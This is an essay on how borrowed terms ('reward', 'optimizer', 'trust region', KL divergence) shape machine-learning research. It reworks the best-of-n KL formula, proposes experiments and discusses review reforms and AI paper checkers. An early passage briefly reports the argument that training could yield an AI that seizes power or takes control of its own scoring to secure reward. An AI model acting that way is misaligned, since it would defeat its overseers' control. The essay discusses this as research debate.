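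A model trained in this way might come to seek high scores, seek something that accompanied them during training, such as a user's approval, or acquire no lasting goal. Each possibility needs its own argument, which is easier to notice if we call the score an "update weight". "Optimizer" causes similar trouble because it can mean a procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, such as Adam, or a system that searches for ways to reach a goal. Training a network with an optimizer in the first sense doesn't automatically make the network an optimizer in the second.

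The charge matters for research taste because the two readings suggest different work. Researchers who expect models to want reward will study how a model might take control of its own scoring, while those who think reward strengthens whatever led to it will study which habits training strengthens. The critics believe loose talk of "optimization" is one reason early alignment research made so little progress.

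Other researchers reply that experienced people think about the process a term refers to and ignore its connotations. When they speak of an expected reward, they mean a weighted average and don't imagine a model looking forward to something. On this view, critics should challenge arguments rather than words. If a word's connotations have led to a false step, rewriting the argument in neutral terms will expose it.

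The two sides have tried rewording a well-known argument that training could produce an AI that seizes power to secure its reward. Defenders say the argument still holds if "reward" is replaced with "whatever led to reinforcement". Critics answer that, without the word "reward", there is less reason to expect the AI to have that goal rather than another.

Researchers also disagree about what to do about these words. Long neutral phrases take up working memory needed for thinking, so some researchers prefer to ask for a concrete example whenever a suspicious word comes up. Others worry that a precise substitute would hide how poorly anyone understands goals and beliefs.

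The defenders also suggest that bad habits of thought form because newcomers often learn the field from people only slightly more experienced, in short conversations that rely on analogies and suggestive words. Careful arguments lose their details as they pass from person to person. If this is right, the words affect taste most while people are choosing their first research problems, and a survey of senior researchers would miss much of the harm.

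All of this rests on personal impressions, and the technical papers offer some support to each side. Chen and colleagues still write that clipping enforces a "local trust region", but they also turned clipping off and reported what happened, so the phrase evidently didn't stop them from running the right experiment. Dwyer and colleagues derived a formula that undermines their name for the method, but they kept using the name.

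### Which links has anyone measured?

Researchers have measured how often clipping takes effect, how scores change without it, and how far the programs' probabilities differ. Anyone can also check which words a paper uses and whether its equations support them. But none of this work measures whether a method's name changes what specialists believe about it, or whether that belief changes their next experiment, so both effects are inferred.

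A randomised experiment could measure how these words affect researchers' beliefs and their research taste. Researchers who train language models would read the same two pages of equations and results for a method like Dwyer and colleagues'. Half would see it under the name "soft trust region" and half under "scaled-ratio update". They would then say whether the method limits how far the policy can move, as a measure of belief, and choose one follow-up experiment, as a measure of taste, from a list that includes testing different radii and matching the learning rate.

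Both questions have a correct answer, because the algebra shows that the method sets no limit and that the learning-rate comparison is the informative one. If 50% of one group and 30% of the other chose to test radii, about 93 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Including both students and experienced researchers would also test the claim that experience protects people from misleading names, but would take a larger sample.

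Measuring misdirected effort across the field would be harder, because it would require a random sample of papers on training stability, a record of which part of training each one changes, and a common set of ablations to show how much each part matters. If papers on clipping were much more common than its effect on results justified, the name could be one cause, but so could the ease of changing clipping limits.

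## When does a borrowed term help, and how can a reader test it?

Loose terms can guide research before anyone has exact ones. The philosopher Mary Hesse argued in the 1960s that a model taken from a familiar subject helps scientists extend a theory of an unfamiliar one. Her reason, quoted on CAUSEweb's page *Hesse on Models*, was that "more is known about the analogy than is known about the subject matter". For example, physicists picture the molecules of a gas as billiard balls. Hesse called the features that molecules and balls share, such as moving and colliding, the positive analogy. The balls' colours, which molecules lack, belong to the negative analogy. The neutral analogy covers features that nobody has checked yet, which give physicists ideas for new experiments.

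Qi and colleagues explored a neutral analogy when they used trust-region theory to choose which policy to measure distance from, and their experiment supported the choice.

Boyd (1993), in *Metaphor and theory change*, builds on Max Black's view that a metaphor doesn't stand for a fixed list of similarities. Boyd calls metaphors that play a central role in developing a theory "theory constitutive" (Cummiskey 2010, *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*). The standard example is the comparison of the mind with a computer. Psychologists spoke of memory "storage" and "retrieval" long before they could say what in the brain does either. If Boyd is right, researchers can't give exact definitions at the outset without already knowing what they hope to find out.

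Camp (2020), in *Imaginative Frames for Scientific Inquiry*, describes how the same process can mislead. A frame, such as a metaphor, affects what people notice about a subject and which features they use to explain the others. When a feature is conspicuous but seems to explain little, people may look for an explanation that makes it more important. For example, "trust region" makes the size of an update conspicuous, so a researcher may credit the update size with gains that had other causes. Camp doesn't test this general account of frames on machine-learning researchers.

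The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* distinguishes using analogy to suggest ideas from using it to justify conclusions, though it adds that the two roles are hard to separate completely. Hesse's argument for models mainly concerns the first role. It gives a researcher a good reason to try a trust region on language models, but a reader needs other evidence to believe that the resulting method limits its updates.

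Strict standards could also slow discovery. Lipton and Steinhardt concede that original ideas are more likely to be unusual and speculative, and that economics journals can take years over a single paper. They would rather people break their rules than leave an idea unshared. Some of their early readers compared research to stochastic gradient descent, a training method that takes quick, noisy steps and tends to converge faster than one that computes each step exactly.

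The comparison to stochastic gradient descent is also a borrowed term, and it can be checked. Stochastic gradient descent tolerates noise because the errors point in different directions and average out. Errors in theoretical names probably accumulate instead, because authors have more reason to choose a name that suggests too much than one that suggests too little.

A better objection is that the people who find new ideas don't have to be the ones who clarify them. Other people did clarify PPO, but that took nearly nine years. Dividing the work this way succeeds only if someone has a reason to do the clarifying.

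A borrowed term helps when it leads to a prediction that a plain description would not, and somebody tests that prediction. Calling in-context learning "Bayesian" helped in this way because it led Falck and colleagues to the martingale test. Some terms can't be tested because nobody has defined them. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) recalls Nicholas Carlini's complaint about InstaHide, a method for training on private data. Carlini argued that nobody could ever write a paper claiming to break InstaHide, because its inventors called it private without defining privacy.

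### Seven checks

A reader can test a borrowed term as follows:

1. Write down what the source theory implies. A trust region, for instance, implies a maximum distance for each update.
2. List the assumptions behind that implication.
3. Compare the equation in the paper with the code.
4. Measure the quantity that the term names while the method runs.
5. Put realistic numbers into any bound.
6. Remove the part that the term names and keep everything else the same.
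7. Compare the method with an equally well-tuned rival that has a plain description.

Most of these checks need only the paper, its code and a calculator. Measuring the named quantity may require a rerun, and the last two checks may require several. Putting numbers into a bound takes minutes, so it is a good first check for a reader with little time.

Listing the assumptions behind a borrowed term can be enough to show whether it helps. An award-winning 2022 paper claimed that training on a condensed dataset protects privacy. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Carlini and others showed that one of the assumptions in its proof was stronger than the result, so anyone who could justify that assumption would not have needed the theorem.

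### How far does best-of-n move a policy?

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, is simple enough to put through all seven checks by hand. An OpenAI paper on summarisation gave a formula in 2020 for how far this selection moves the output from the reference policy:

KL(best-of-n ‖ reference) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Later studies used the formula to examine reward overoptimisation. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the right-hand side is actually a loose upper bound, and that to their knowledge nobody has recalculated the original results.

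Suppose the reference policy chooses between two answers and gives the better one a probability of 0.1. The largest KL divergence any policy can have from it is ln 10, or about 2.30, which is reached by always giving the better answer. The formula gives 5.91 for n = 1,000, so it can't always give the exact divergence.

The derivation ranks each response by u, the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower. It assumes that no two responses tie, so u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the best of n responses has density n × uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this density over the chosen responses gives the formula. However, two copies of the same response tie, and so do any two correct answers when the reward is pass or fail.

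**Code.** A best-of-n program doesn't compute a KL divergence, but small changes to the program can change the divergence. Suppose it discards duplicates and keeps drawing until it has n different responses. In the two-answer example with n = 2, it then always returns the better answer. The divergence is 2.30 but the formula gives 0.19, so the formula isn't an upper bound for this program.

If the program breaks ties at random, it treats responses with equal scores alike, so the KL divergence between the two policies equals the divergence between their score distributions, which is much easier to estimate. With pass-or-fail rewards, estimating it requires only the reference policy's pass rate q, because best-of-n raises that rate to 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

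**Realistic numbers.** The table compares the formula with the exact divergence for one prompt with a pass-or-fail reward.

| n | Formula | Exact, pass rate 10% | Exact, pass rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.42 | 0.69 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.29 | 0.69 |

The formula is much more accurate for summaries that a reward model scores on a continuous scale. If a 30-token summary has an average probability of 0.7 per token, its overall probability is about 0.00002. Even a thousand draws would rarely repeat it, and two different summaries would rarely get exactly the same score. Correcting the formula would therefore probably change the original summarisation results very little. The correction matters for mathematics problems with pass-or-fail rewards, however long the responses are.

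Removing the formula changes none of the responses, since the program never used it. Only conclusions that depend on the distance from the reference policy might fail without it.

The obvious plain alternative to KL divergence is the number of samples, n. It is enough to work out how much compute best-of-n uses, but only KL divergence can be used to compare best-of-n with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. With a pass rate of 10%, best-of-4 passes 34% of the time. Suppose a trained policy also passes 34% of the time and has a KL divergence of 0.40. The formula gives 0.64 for best-of-4, which would mean it moved further from the base model than the trained policy did to get the same result. The exact value is 0.22, so it actually moved about half as far.

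The theory also makes a stronger prediction, which does not follow from the description "pick the best of four". For a single prompt with a pass-or-fail reward, best-of-n has the same distribution as the KL-penalised optimum for some value of β, about 0.645 in this example. No policy with the same pass rate can be closer to the reference policy, so any report of a closer one must contain an error.

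KL divergence is therefore a helpful borrowed term for best-of-n. The theorem behind the formula holds when no scores tie, and the mistake was to write the result as an equality without that condition.

### Asking authors to check themselves

The easiest remedy is Lipton and Steinhardt's question of whether authors would rely on their own explanation. But authors who sincerely believe a wrong explanation will answer yes. The test would be stricter if they had to write down a prediction before running the experiment.

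Lipton and Steinhardt also suggest that reviewers ask themselves, "Might I have accepted this paper if the authors had done a worse job?" Suppose one paper improves a score with a single simple idea and reports two other ideas that failed. Another gets the same score by combining all three without an ablation. Readers learn more from the first paper, but it may look less impressive, and the question is meant to correct for that. The only evidence Lipton and Steinhardt give that their advice works is their own statement that following these standards has almost always been worth the effort.

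Lin and Liu, whose audit found no dedicated sections on identification assumptions, want a formal rule. A paper would have to:

- say in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim
- name the strategy that identifies the effect
- number its assumptions and give reasons to believe them
- offer a test, a sensitivity analysis or a possible refuting result for each core assumption
- explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed

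They apply the rule to the well-known paper on a circuit in GPT-2. The paper's abstract would state a causal claim that depends on the circuit being complete and on patching not activating parallel pathways. The main text would add the assumption that the chosen score captures the behaviour of interest.

Their best evidence that disclosure could help comes from sparse autoencoders. Several papers treated the features these tools find as a model's basic units, without stating this as an assumption. Later researchers found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Stating the assumption would have shown readers what to test. But those researchers found the problem anyway, so the case shows at most that disclosure might have saved time.

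The rule is also easier to satisfy than it looks. Authors can meet the fourth requirement by describing a result that would count against their claim, without running any experiment. Lin and Liu also let them avoid the rule by describing their findings without causal words. That would be an improvement if the claim became weaker too, but authors could still make the same claim with a phrase such as "the circuit for refusal". Lin and Liu acknowledge that the new sections could become boilerplate, and they want reviewers to tell real assumptions from perfunctory ones, which adds to the reviewers' work. They report no trial of the rule.

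They would like NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, the main machine-learning conferences, to add it to their submission checklists. The NeurIPS checklist already asks whether authors state all the assumptions of each theoretical result and prove it. Authors whose theorem is correct but doesn't cover their method can truthfully answer yes. A more useful item would ask whether the method as run satisfies the assumptions, and what the bound equals in the paper's own experiments. For Trust Region Masking, the bound would be 4.1 on a scale where no gain can exceed 1. Authors could calculate the bound in a few minutes, and a reviewer could check it with a calculator.

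Checklists can also do harm. Lipton and Steinhardt worry that overworked reviewers already reward formulaic papers over ambitious ones, and a longer checklist could make that worse.

### A place to publish corrections

Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that reforming peer review can prevent flawed papers. NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, reviewers have only a few weeks, and finding a deep flaw often takes longer. Schaeffer and colleagues propose a conference track for refutations and critiques, with each critique linked to the paper it concerns.

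Schaeffer and colleagues mainly argue that critics currently have little to gain. One researcher found that a new optimiser had beaten only a badly tuned baseline, but didn't write this up beyond social media because the field wouldn't value the publication. A critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples appeared in the journal *Distill* and has received 2% as many citations as the original. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that they rely on anecdotes, because there is little peer-reviewed evidence about such critiques. The present system does sometimes work. In 2018, a paper that challenged the "internal covariate shift" explanation got into the main track of NeurIPS.

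The proposed track would suit critiques of many borrowed terms, because it would accept critiques of results that are reproducible and technically correct but misleadingly explained. It would reject nitpicking, so a critic of "trust region" would have to show that the name had consequences, perhaps by finding updates that clipping should have blocked.

A refutation can be wrong too. Schaeffer and colleagues mention critics who declared a defence against adversarial attacks ineffective, then found errors in their own experiments and revised the claim. Schaeffer and colleagues' proposal would let the criticised authors take part in the review, which is fairer but takes up those authors' time and means reviewers have to settle a dispute.

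NeurIPS has since taken a smaller step by making the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, an official track of its 2026 conference (*MLRC 2026*). Careful failures to reproduce a result are as welcome as confirmations. The conference opens on 6 December 2026, so it is too early to know whether the track will change what authors write.

The new track is also poorly suited to challenging misleading names. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires reproducibility to be the central focus and covers only papers published since 2025, which excludes those that introduced PPO and GRPO. A study of clipping that confirmed every score in a newer paper would still not examine the name unless it also tested the claims the name implies. Critics must first get their work accepted by the journal TMLR, and NeurIPS then checks whether it suits the track.

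### AI tools that check papers

Language models can do some of the checking at a scale reviewers can't match. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 published papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and TMLR. They used one call to look for mistakes and a second to remove false alarms. The system reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, 54% of which were in mathematics or formulas.

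Bianchi and colleagues then checked 316 reported mistakes in 60 papers by hand and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. All 60 papers had at least one mistake that the system flagged as potentially serious, so the figure may differ for other papers. At this rate, a reviewer using the system would check about five reports per paper, and roughly one of them would be wrong.

They planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers to see how many the tool would miss. It found 60% of them, including 66.7% of those in mathematics and 55.9% of those in the text. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones would probably find more.

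Bianchi and colleagues looked only for errors with a clear right answer. This is the main limitation for borrowed terms, and a better model wouldn't remove it. Their tool might well catch an inverted ratio in a KL estimate, but there is no clear reason for it to report the name "soft trust region" when the method's equations are all correct. A statement such as "α is the radius" falls somewhere in between, because a reader can test it against the equations.

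*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) includes a prompt for AI referees that comes closer to McDermott's renaming check, with the instruction to "pin the mathematical OBJECT, not its name". Under the same prompt, the referee must also try to fill a gap with standard knowledge before reporting it. That is sensible for a terse proof, but when a term is borrowed, the gap between the theorem and the method may be what a reader needs to know about.

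Other developers want to prevent the problem while a paper is being written. *pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) describes a system of 23 AI agents that turns a researcher's hypothesis into a draft paper on machine-learning theory. Its instructions require intervention experiments for causal claims. An internal reviewer can't give a draft more than 4 points if a main claim lacks a pointer to evidence or a formal claim lacks a proof sketch.

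The system also keeps its theoretical and experimental work partly separate. Abdelmoneum and colleagues observed while building it that agents which shared too much too early settled on the same framing and inherited each other's blind spots, though they haven't measured the effect. If the same is true of people, a laboratory could have someone who hasn't read the derivation design the ablations.

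A run costs between $2 and $600, depending on the settings, and people still have to judge whether the science is correct. Abdelmoneum and colleagues say a proper evaluation is the next step. The design could encourage mathiness, because one agent argues for novel mathematical theory and another for the most compelling story. The internal reviewer accepts a proof sketch whether or not the theorem covers the experiments. As tools like this make correct theorems easier to produce, reviewers will have to spend more of their time checking whether a theorem is relevant.

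Researchers could plant errors to test whether AI checkers can help readers judge borrowed terms. They could take papers with accurate plain descriptions, replace some of the descriptions with borrowed terms that imply too much, and count how many replacements a checker flags. They should also include borrowed terms that fit, because a checker that flags every use of "Bayesian" would only give reviewers more false alarms.
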